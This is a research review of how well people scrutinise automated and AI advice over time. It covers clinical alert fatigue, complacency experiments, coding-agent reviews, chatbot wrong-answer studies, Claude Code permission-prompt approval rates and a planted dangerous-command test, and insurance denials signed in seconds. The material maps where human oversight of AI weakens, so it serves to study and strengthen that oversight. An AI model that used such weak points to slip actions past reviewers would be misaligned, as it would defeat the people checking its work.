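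At Duke, hospital clinicians closed one-click alerts in a little over 2 seconds but took about 7 when they had to select or type a reply. They may have spent the extra time thinking about the alert or just filling in the form. Poly and colleagues say that hard stops could reduce inappropriate overrides but recommend using them cautiously. A hard stop based on a rule that is wrong about a particular patient could delay a drug the patient needs.

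Few researchers have tested whether these changes protect patients. Of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues, 18 examined ways to reduce alert fatigue, but only five assessed clinical outcomes.

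## Experiments in which people check an automated aid

Alert logs rarely show whether a clinician's response was correct, and researchers cannot tell from them whether a clinician was tired or had learned that most alerts are unimportant. In an experiment, researchers can plant errors in an aid's advice and count how many of the errors people catch. They can also change one condition at a time, such as how reliable the aid is, how long people have been awake or how much they earn for a correct answer.

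### Watching a computer that watches the gauges

Research on automation complacency grew out of concern that airline pilots were checking reliable systems too little. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they considered the first evidence that such complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main task, they steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The computer's reliability either stayed the same throughout or alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose computer had constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching the faults it missed.

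*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report, gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments. Each 10-minute block contained 16 faults. The computer caught 14 of them at the high setting and 9 at the low one, which left the person 2 or 7 to find. After the fourth block, people whose computer alternated between the settings caught more than 80% of the remaining faults, while those whose computer stayed at one setting continued to catch few.

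This is weak evidence of fatigue. The gap between the groups widened because people with the alternating computer improved, and the report does not describe a steady decline in the other group. Whether the constant computer was highly reliable also made no clear difference. If people had been responding only to how rarely the computer missed a fault, those with 2 such faults to find should have missed a larger share than those with 7. However, only 24 people took part, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

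Dividing attention between tasks seems to have mattered more than time. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught the faults the computer missed very efficiently, and the computer's reliability made no difference. In the main experiment, the researchers had told people to concentrate on steering and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, but also to watch for its failures. The researchers switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes. People who had used the computer with constant reliability then detected more faults, so they could have caught more earlier, but they never matched the other group.

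According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, experts too are prone to complacency and automation bias. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

A driving simulator experiment provides clearer evidence of a decline over time. People spent 40 minutes in a simulated, partially automated car, watching for hazards that the automation might fail to handle. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and fewer when the researchers made the monitoring more demanding. This supports the overload theories of vigilance. But hazards on a road pass quickly, while a recommendation, like a mammogram, usually stays on the screen until the reviewer responds.

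*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reports a change in the opposite direction. People monitored a decision aid whose accuracy declined without announcement. The longer they had monitored it, the smaller the decline needed for them to report a failure. They had also seen more of the aid's answers by then, so better evidence could have outweighed any loss of attention.

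### Complex cases and interruptions

If people accept wrong advice because they are overloaded, they should accept more of it when cases are complex or someone interrupts them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested this with 120 medical students in their last two years. Each student prescribed drugs for nine simulated patients, with decision support that was correct, incorrect or absent.

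Incorrect decision support increased omission errors (missed problems) by 25% to 33%, depending on the type of scenario. Students also made commission errors (following wrong advice) at rates of 52% to 66%. Neither complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias.

A further analysis found that students who made omission errors had experienced less mental load than those who did not, the opposite of the pattern expected if overload caused these errors. The low load may not have caused them either, because a student who trusts the software and skips the drug reference has less to think about. Less checking could therefore explain both the low load and the missed problem.

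Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi then examined how thoroughly the students had checked their prescriptions. Students checked less when they had decision support than when they worked alone. When the software was wrong, less checking was associated with more errors. The experiment shows that an aid can reduce checking even in people who have not been reviewing its advice for hours.

### A night without sleep

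Researchers in Berlin tested whether sleep-deprived people would rely more on an automated aid. They trained 32 engineering students to manage a simulated life-support system, in which faults affected conditions such as oxygen and pressure. Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first.

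Each session had five 40-minute blocks. During the middle three, an aid diagnosed faults and students decided whether to accept each diagnosis. The readings they needed to check a diagnosis stayed hidden until they clicked on them, so the researchers could count how many relevant readings each student opened. The aid was right every time until the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Half the students therefore saw this error during the day and half at night.

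| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant readings opened before acting | 92% | 97% |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Tired students checked the aid more, and only 1 of them followed its wrong advice, compared with 7 of the rested students. If sleep loss made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 4 times in 100. That is fairly good evidence for such a small experiment, but each student saw only one wrong diagnosis. The evidence for the increase in checking is stronger because it was measured over many correct diagnoses.

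With the extra checking, students rated the night session as more effortful and responded more slowly to a secondary task. The researchers concluded that tired people protect the task they consider most important by neglecting others. Some students had an aid that also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. When these students had to manage faults by hand again, they had more trouble at night than during the day.

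The seven rested students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked less and less as the daytime session went on, and they opened only 62% of the relevant readings for that fault. The other nine opened all of them. At night, students became sleepier from block to block, but their checking showed no clear decline. Growing trust in an aid that had always been right explains this pattern better than fatigue does.

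These results may not apply to ordinary night work. The students knew that they were short of sleep and that the aid could be wrong, and they had to stay careful for only one night. They could also check the aid with a click, whereas a doctor who had to phone another hospital to verify a recommendation might respond to tiredness differently. The students had also lost sleep before the session began, which is different from becoming fatigued by reviewing.

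### Programmers and silent defects

AI agents produce work that takes longer to check than a single diagnosis. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. Most participants rated their skill in the programming language as intermediate, and six were beginners. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was visibly wrong, because it failed an automatic check and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

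In one task, the program had to calculate a customer's balance, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The fix rate ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest. More skilled programmers did better, but frequent users of AI agents did not. The researchers reconstructed what participants did in each task, which shows where the other 43 attempts failed.

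| What happened | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| No checking beyond the required automatic check | 6 |
| General checking only, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Testing for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Producing evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognising the defect but not fixing it | 4 |

People did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a log that recorded only whether they had checked would have made their oversight look good. More effort might have helped in the first two rows of the table. In the last three rows, participants had already looked for specific problems, which suggests that they lacked skill or understanding.

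Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks in which they left the defect unfixed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Time was the clearest sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they did not. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by how much they typed could therefore overlook the most careful ones.

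### Whether programmers' scrutiny changed during the session

Participants fixed more silent defects later in the session, 51% in the last three tasks compared with 28% in the first three. They did some extra checking in about 92% of tasks throughout, but their checks became more useful, and they recognised the defect in 54% of the later tasks, up from 31%.

This improvement does not show that reviewers resist fatigue. After the third task, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants which of their solutions had worked. One participant, who had expected to pass all three and had failed one, then suspected a trap and checked more carefully. Because everyone received this feedback, the researchers could not separate its effect from those of practice or time. The silent-defect tasks took about eight minutes on average, so six tasks of that length would take less than an hour.

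The order of the tasks may help explain why scrutiny changes. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success is unlikely to have tired anyone, but it could have restored trust in the agent. In interviews before the experiment, one of 12 other AI users likewise described checking the system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing well.

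The evidence on task order is weak. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. The paper's overall success rate for silent defects after a visible failure also implies 14 fixes, but these two groups total 13. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In a larger set of three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people adopt wrong answers from an AI assistant when they could work out the right one. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* calls this "cognitive surrender", defined as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

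Participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes more thought. A chatbot appeared beside the puzzle, and people could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong, even though they consulted it on only a little over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of about 1.1, using the measures introduced earlier. People were poor at telling wrong advice from right, and needed strong evidence before rejecting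 it.

Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, though about half its answers were wrong. People who reported greater trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit made thinking harder, reducing accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). They followed its right answers less often with the limit (67%) than without it (80%), perhaps because some ran out of time to enter them. The drop was larger for right answers than for wrong ones, but the difference could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no reliable evidence that time pressure made people less selective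 about advice.

If people with unlimited time had usually been checking the advice, a 30-second limit should have made many of them accept more wrong answers. No such increase appeared, which suggests that most people who followed wrong advice did little checking even without the limit. But answers lost to the time limit could have hidden a moderate increase.

### What bonuses and feedback changed

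The third experiment tested whether bonuses and feedback would make people check more. Half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other half received neither bonuses nor feedback. The table includes the sensitivity and criterion calculated from the published rates for people who consulted the chatbot.

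| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Criterion, c | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Correct answers on a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with bonuses and feedback rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not simply more suspicious. Rational inattention predicts this rise in sensitivity when people find it worthwhile to gather more evidence.

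The result suggests that people made some of the errors because they were unwilling to check the advice, rather than unable to. Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should have been about equally able, and both had the same puzzles and the same chatbot. If people in the control group had followed wrong advice only because they could not recognise it, 20 cents would not have helped. For every 100 wrong answers from the chatbot, the control group followed 80 and the other group about 58. People could therefore have avoided at least 22 of the 80 errors, or more than a quarter, under better conditions.

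With bonuses and feedback, people solved 64% of the puzzles they faced without the chatbot but rejected only 42% of its wrong answers. Some people who accepted wrong answers may have been unable to solve the puzzle, and others may have thought 20 cents too little for the effort. The gap between the two figures suggests that some accepted advice they could have recognised as wrong, but the comparison is rough because people who chose to consult the chatbot may have been worse at the puzzles.

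Shaw and Nave cannot say how much of the improvement came from the bonus, because everyone who received a bonus also received feedback. Both gave people more reason to check the chatbot's answers, since the bonus rewarded correct answers and the feedback showed that the chatbot was often wrong. Feedback may also have taught people that the puzzles were tricky. Learning that the chatbot was often wrong cannot explain the whole improvement, because people also did much better on the puzzle they solved without the chatbot.

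The result may not apply to professional reviewers. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than a hospital would accept, and the participants were not at the end of a shift. The experiment shows that people who have done only a few puzzles already hold back effort, but it did not test whether fatigue makes them hold back more. To test that, researchers would have to offer the same bonus to fresh and tired reviewers.

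### Separating time spent reviewing from trust

None of these experiments compared people who had just spent hours reviewing advice with people who were equally experienced with the aid but had just started a session. The flight simulation and the life-support system came closest because people used them for two hours or more, but users gained experience of the aid during that time, so their trust and tiredness grew together. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research by Guangrui Fan and others on the fatigue that repeatedly checking AI-written code can cause. Evidence that reviewing is tiring would not show how many more errors tired reviewers miss.

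A direct test of fatigue's effect would first let all participants learn how reliable an aid is. Researchers would then randomly assign them to three hours of either demanding work without the aid or light work. Afterwards, everyone would review the same recommendations, some of them wrong. Because both groups had seen the same record of successes and failures, learned trust in the aid could not explain a difference in how many errors they caught. To test decision fatigue in the strict sense, researchers would instead compare demanding work that required many decisions with equally long and difficult work that required few.

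An experiment to test whether tired reviewers miss more of an aid's errors would need to be large. Suppose fresh reviewers catch 60% of wrong recommendations and tired ones catch 50%. Each group would have to judge about 390 wrong recommendations to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if some reviewers are consistently better than others. If the aid were wrong 10% of the time, each group would have to review about 3,900 recommendations. Researchers could plant more errors to reduce this number, but participants might then notice that the aid was unreliable and check it more carefully than they would at work.

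## Workplace records and surveys of people reviewing AI output

An experiment that compared fresh and tired reviewers would need thousands of recommendations. Code repositories and AI companies already have records on that scale, from people doing their own work. But these records rarely show which recommendations were wrong, and most cover people's work over months, not hours.

### Reviews of AI-written code

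Programmers on the website GitHub propose changes to software through pull requests, which another person normally reviews before the change becomes part of the program. AI agents now submit pull requests too. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied how people reviewed pull requests from five coding agents between January and July 2025. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 of these pull requests and who together completed 11,429 reviews over 207 days.

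The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second half. The rate rose for about 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, it rose unevenly from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last tenth.

If reviewers had been making less effort, their comments might have become vaguer or more repetitive. Yu and colleagues scored 10,104 comments on how varied their vocabulary was, how unpredictable their wording was, how often they referred to specific pieces of code, and whether they asked a question or called for an action. None of the four measures declined steadily, and the average comment length stayed at about 17 or 18 words.

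This is weak evidence that scrutiny held steady. A reviewer who approves a change without reading it may write no comment, so the least careful reviews could be missing from the analysis. Yu and colleagues also used a language model to compare the overall content and style of the comments. Reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones more than chance would explain, but the differences varied from person to person. Moving to another project could have caused this as easily as a loss of attention.

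### Why approval might rise

Complacency could explain the higher approval rate, if reviewers checked less because earlier changes had turned out well. Their trust could also have been justified, if they had learned which kinds of change the agents handled reliably and stopped asking for needless revisions. The agents may have improved during those seven months, or people may have learned to give them easier or more clearly described tasks. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people who rely on agents slowly lose some of the skill they need to check the agents' work.

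Approval of changes written by humans showed no clear trend over the same months in overlapping repositories, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Approval of agents' changes still rose with reviewers' experience after Yu and colleagues allowed for the date and, separately, for the size of each change. Approval did not follow the date more closely than it followed experience, as it should have if better agents were the cause. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate, and Yu and colleagues accept that improving agents may have contributed.

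Knowing how many flawed changes reviewers approved would help settle the question. If reviewers always approve 90% of sound changes, the approval rate could have risen from 30.5% to 36.6% in either of the two ways shown in the table.

| | Share of changes that are sound | Flawed changes that reviewers approve | Approval rate | Share of approved changes that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier half | 26% | 10% | 30.5% | 24% |
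| Later half, if agents improved | 33% | 10% | 36.6% | 18% |
| Later half, if reviewers checked less | 26% | 18% | 36.6% | 37% |

The approval rate is the same in both later cases, but flawed changes make up twice as large a share of the approved code if reviewers checked less. Yu and colleagues had no data on faults found after approval.

Whatever caused the rise, the study provides little evidence about fatigue within a shift. The reviewers averaged about 29 reviews each over nearly 30 weeks, or roughly one a week. The analysis also orders each person's reviews by experience, without accounting for the time of day, so a review late in the series could have been the first task of the morning.

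### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Programmers who work with an agent directly make many more decisions than these reviewers did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure, so the difference is weak evidence that the acceptance rate is rising.

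Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex. That may be right, but if 97% of the commands were harmless and useful, someone who read every one carefully would approve the same share. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they are willing to disagree with the agent. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with, because they may dislike an approach that is safe.

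The approval rate also leaves out actions that users allow without seeing a prompt. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's instruction and the point where the agent stops.)

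Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, because someone who approves every step can stop the agent without interrupting it, by refusing the next step. But interruptions are an imperfect sign of scrutiny. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about 32%, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up earlier.

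Some of the growing trust in agents appears justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Supervisors should need to intervene less when an agent makes fewer mistakes.

### A decline within a session

Anthropic also ran an experiment that is more relevant to fatigue. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were in an evaluation but not that it concerned how they responded to prompts. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Those who saw it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

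Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which software decides whether to allow each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, and the rate did not change with the length of the session, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise as dangerous.

The drop from 17% to 5% is large, and it is more relevant than most of the evidence from courts or clinics because it concerns people approving an AI system's actions. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position or how many testers had answered 50 prompts. Those who got that far may have been the people who clicked fastest.

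The testers also had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own projects, because a mistake could not damage anything they owned. Anthropic published the result in an article promoting auto mode, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Even if the decline is real, tiredness may not be the cause, because 50 harmless prompts also give a tester reason to trust the next one. Giving some testers a rest before the dangerous command would help separate the two explanations. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so readers cannot tell whether testers became worse at distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones or only more willing to approve commands in general.

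### Survey reports of "AI brain fry"

Surveys can record how the work feels, which approval logs do not show. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), an article in Harvard Business Review, describes a survey by the consultancy BCG of 1,488 US workers at large companies. In the article, "AI brain fry" means mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it.

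Respondents reported whether they had "ever" experienced this fatigue, so someone who had one bad afternoon and someone who felt exhausted every day could both answer yes. Because the definition includes AI as the cause, respondents also had to decide for themselves why they were tired. The 14% is the share of AI users who remember at least one episode that they blame on AI, not the share who feel this fatigue during a typical shift.

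Reviewing AI output seems more tiring than other uses of AI. In *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose AI tasks needed more oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Some respondents also said they made more small mistakes when they felt this way.

The survey was cross-sectional, meaning it questioned people only once, so it cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue. Employers may assign the most oversight to people whose jobs are already demanding, and tired people may rate the same amount of checking as heavier. Each respondent also rated both oversight and fatigue on the same questionnaire, so a bad mood could have raised both ratings.

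BCG advises companies on how to introduce AI, which is also the subject of the study's recommendations. Rogelberg reports that brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support, and that Julie Bedard, who co-wrote the study, wants companies to redesign jobs around AI. BCG's commercial interest is a reason to want the full questionnaire and an independent survey, though it does not make the answers false. According to BCG's summary of the study, AI can also relieve emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks, so the survey is not evidence that AI makes all work more tiring.

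The survey is useful evidence that some people find overseeing AI exhausting, but nobody checked how many of the AI's errors they caught. In the Berlin experiment, students who had missed a night's sleep said the work took more effort but checked the aid more thoroughly, so how tired reviewers say they are is not a reliable measure of how carefully they check.

### Colonoscopies with and without an AI aid

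An AI aid could also make up for a tired person's lapses. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI aids mark suspicious areas on the live video, so a doctor whose attention has wandered gets a second chance to notice them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

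*Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, published in JAMA Network Open in 2023, examined whether AI assistance during colonoscopy changed the relation between time of day and detection. Without AI, the detection rate was much lower late in a half-day of work than early in it, but with AI the two rates were almost equal. The 1,780 patients came from two randomised trials, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy*, a review from the same year. Some of the AI systems in those trials also monitored how fast the doctor withdrew the camera.

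*Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a newer conference abstract from Montreal, reports the opposite pattern. It analysed 1,700 procedures, comparing the first three in the doctor's daily schedule with the fourth to seventh.

| | Detection rate, early | Detection rate, late |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 analysis, without AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| 2023 analysis, with AI | 23.0% | 22.1% |
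| Montreal, without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Montreal, with AI | 49.9% | 39.9% |

In the 2023 analysis, without AI, the odds of finding an adenoma were 2.42 times as high in early appointments as in late ones (95% interval 1.31 to 4.47). With AI, the ratio was 0.96 (0.71 to 1.29). If the relation between time of day and adenoma detection were the same with and without AI, a gap this large between the two ratios would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The original trials randomly assigned patients to AI, but not to early or late appointments, so the early and late patients may have differed in other ways.

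The Montreal result is less certain. Detection fell by 10 percentage points with AI and rose by 1.5 without it. The published intervals imply a 95% interval for this 11.5-point difference that runs from just below zero to about 24 points. The study was a secondary analysis of ordinary clinical use, in which the procedures with and without AI may have differed in difficulty.

The Montreal team proposes alert fatigue as the explanation. This is consistent with the finding that, late in the day, doctors with AI found about as many adenomas as doctors without it, as would happen if those with AI ignored its marks. But the abstract gives no figures on how doctors responded to individual marks, which would test the explanation directly.

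Other studies do not resolve the disagreement. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a trial at several hospitals, found that AI increased detection by 11.0% before noon and 15.6% after noon. This agrees with the 2023 analysis, but the difference between morning and afternoon is modest. The additional adenomas were also no larger than 5 millimetres, and AI did not change the number of larger ones found.

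*The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis* notes that some earlier research even found better detection in the afternoon, and that the result may depend on whether the doctor had worked all day or started at noon.

A steady detection rate with AI would not prove that the doctor stayed equally attentive all day. The doctor's own search could get worse while the aid pointed out more of what the doctor had missed, and the combined result would look the same until the aid missed something too. These studies measured how many adenomas the doctor and the aid found together. They did not measure how well the doctor rejected false marks or noticed adenomas that the aid had failed to mark, so they are better evidence of how much an aid helps a tired doctor than of how well that doctor can review its output.

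### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Scrutiny can also be minimal from the first case of the day. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the PxDx system at Cigna, a large US health insurer. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis code was one that Cigna accepted as a reason for the test or treatment. If it was not, a doctor employed by Cigna signed a denial of payment.

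Company records showed that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they denied over two months in 2022. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

Tiredness is unlikely to explain reviews this short. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. At the average speed, that would take about 40 hours, or one working week out of more than eight. At five minutes per claim, it would take about 10,000 hours and require around 30 full-time doctors. Cigna had not provided enough reviewing time for even a well-rested doctor to read the files.

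Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that the usual process for denying a claim, review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. The claims were typically for similar amounts, so paying them had often been cheaper. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to its claim review system in 2014, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than a thorough review of each claim could have cost.

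Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Doctors therefore had a reason to work fast and would seldom learn about a mistake. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, pursued an appeal over a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his records and judged the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

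Cigna (2023) disputes this account, saying that the software only matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence or algorithm, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody loses care because of it. In a longer reply, Cigna added that the system covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and most patients who used a provider in Cigna's network pay nothing extra.

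Some of these points are fair. If a claim fails only because someone entered the wrong code, a doctor reading the file may have little to add. PxDx is also much simpler than the AI systems that programmers or radiologists review. But van Terheyden's case shows that a patient's records can contain a good reason for a test even when the codes do not show it. The Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* gives Cigna's position that a doctor individually reviews unmatched claims, in groups of no more than 50, but an average of 1.2 seconds per claim is too short for an individual review in any ordinary sense.

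Cigna also said that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers. ProPublica replied that it had never reported an incentive to deny, and that Cigna had given no evidence of how much of the savings it passed on. The scorecards are evidence of pressure to work quickly, not of an incentive to deny, but in a system that proposes only denials, the quickest response is to sign them all. Shorter shifts would not have changed that unless Cigna had also given its doctors the files and the time to read them.

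## What the evidence predicts for a shift spent reviewing AI advice

Cigna's doctors had too little time to read the files, no matter how alert they were. Reviewers with enough time may still catch fewer errors as a shift goes on, and fatigue is only one possible reason. They may also have grown used to the prompts, learned to trust the AI, or had more items to get through. These causes need different remedies, and each should leave a different pattern in a log of the shift.

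### Predictions for five mechanisms

Testing the predictions below would require a log of the time of every decision and break, the number of prompts, and an independent judgement of which recommendations were wrong. "Scrutiny" in the table means the catch rate, read together with the false rejection rate.

| Mechanism | When scrutiny should fall | What should restore it | What would count against it | Evidence |
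|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costlier effort | With time since the last break | A break | The same catch rate before and after breaks | Mixed |
| Habituation | With the number of low-value prompts seen, persisting the next day | A long period with few such prompts | Full recovery overnight | Moderate |
| Complacency | As the AI's run of correct advice grows | A visible failure | No change after a visible failure | Strong for the fall, weak for the recovery |
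| Workload | Whenever items per hour rise, at any time of day | A slower pace | The same catch rate in busy and quiet hours | Moderate |
| Vigilance loss | Early in a session, when errors are rare | A break or a change of task | A steady catch rate through the first hour | Strong in laboratory watches, weak for self-paced review |

"Strong" means that controlled experiments largely agree. "Moderate" means that several studies point the same way but allow other explanations. "Mixed" means that good studies disagree. "Weak" means that the support comes from a few cases or a very different task.

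The evidence that effort becomes harder the longer people work is mixed. Scottish nurses referred more callers the longer they went without a break, but Swedish nurses did not. Decision fatigue in the strict sense means that effort becomes harder with the number of decisions made, not the hours worked. Choudhury and Saravanan describe a study of 605,835 forecasts in which financial analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many. This could reflect either decision fatigue or less time for each forecast.

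The main evidence for habituation is that doctors in Los Angeles used a depression alert less after seeing many other alerts in the previous 90 days. Complacency has better support because experimenters could control how reliable the computer aid was. When its reliability stayed constant, people caught few of the faults it missed. The idea that people start checking again after they see an aid fail is based on a small number of programming tasks.

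The best evidence on workload comes from airport security. Screening systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and record whether the officer inspecting the images notices them. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez. When officers viewed more than 5.4 images a minute, the share of inserted threats they found dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The share held steady at slower rates.

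Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, found the same pattern in 642,035 inserted images seen by 1,482 screeners, but the effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in time on task lowered the odds of finding a threat by about 2.5%, and differences between screeners were much larger. The sessions lasted no more than 25 minutes, so they provide little evidence about a whole shift.

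Vigilance reliably declines during laboratory monitoring tasks. Mammogram readers, however, showed no clear sign of a steep early decline, and their images stay on the screen, as most AI recommendations do.

Some of these predictions are hard to tell apart in an ordinary log. Busy periods raise the number of items per hour and also make it harder to take a break, so to separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare equally busy hours at different times since a break. Habituation and complacency both grow with experience and persist after a night's sleep, but only habituation predicts a decline when the AI makes frequent mistakes and also sends many trivial prompts.

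### One shift in numbers

Suppose a reviewer handles 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and 4% of them, or 8, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors throughout the shift misses an average of 2.4. If the catch rate instead falls in a straight line from 70% at the start to 50% at the end, it averages 60%, and the reviewer misses an average of 3.2.

| | Recommendations | Minutes for each | Errors | Average catch rate | Errors missed |
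|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady scrutiny | 200 | 2.4 | 8 | 70% | 2.4 |
| Falling scrutiny | 200 | 2.4 | 8 | 60% | 3.2 |
| Double volume, steady scrutiny | 400 | 1.2 | 16 | 70% | 4.8 |
| Double volume, falling scrutiny | 400 | 1.2 | 16 | 60% | 6.4 |

The decline adds 0.8 missed errors a shift, or four in a five-day week. Doubling the volume to 400 recommendations adds more than that even if the reviewer stays just as careful, but only because there are more errors to miss. One reviewer would then miss 4.8 errors, the same total as two reviewers with 200 recommendations each. Giving all 400 to one person is worse only if having less time for each one lowers the catch rate. Each drop of ten percentage points would add 1.6 missed errors.

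It is uncertain how much the catch rate would drop. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) also halved the time per image, giving people either 10 or 5 seconds, and Latscha and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that time pressure harms performance. But people who consulted a chatbot about puzzles followed its wrong answers about as often with a 30-second limit as without one.

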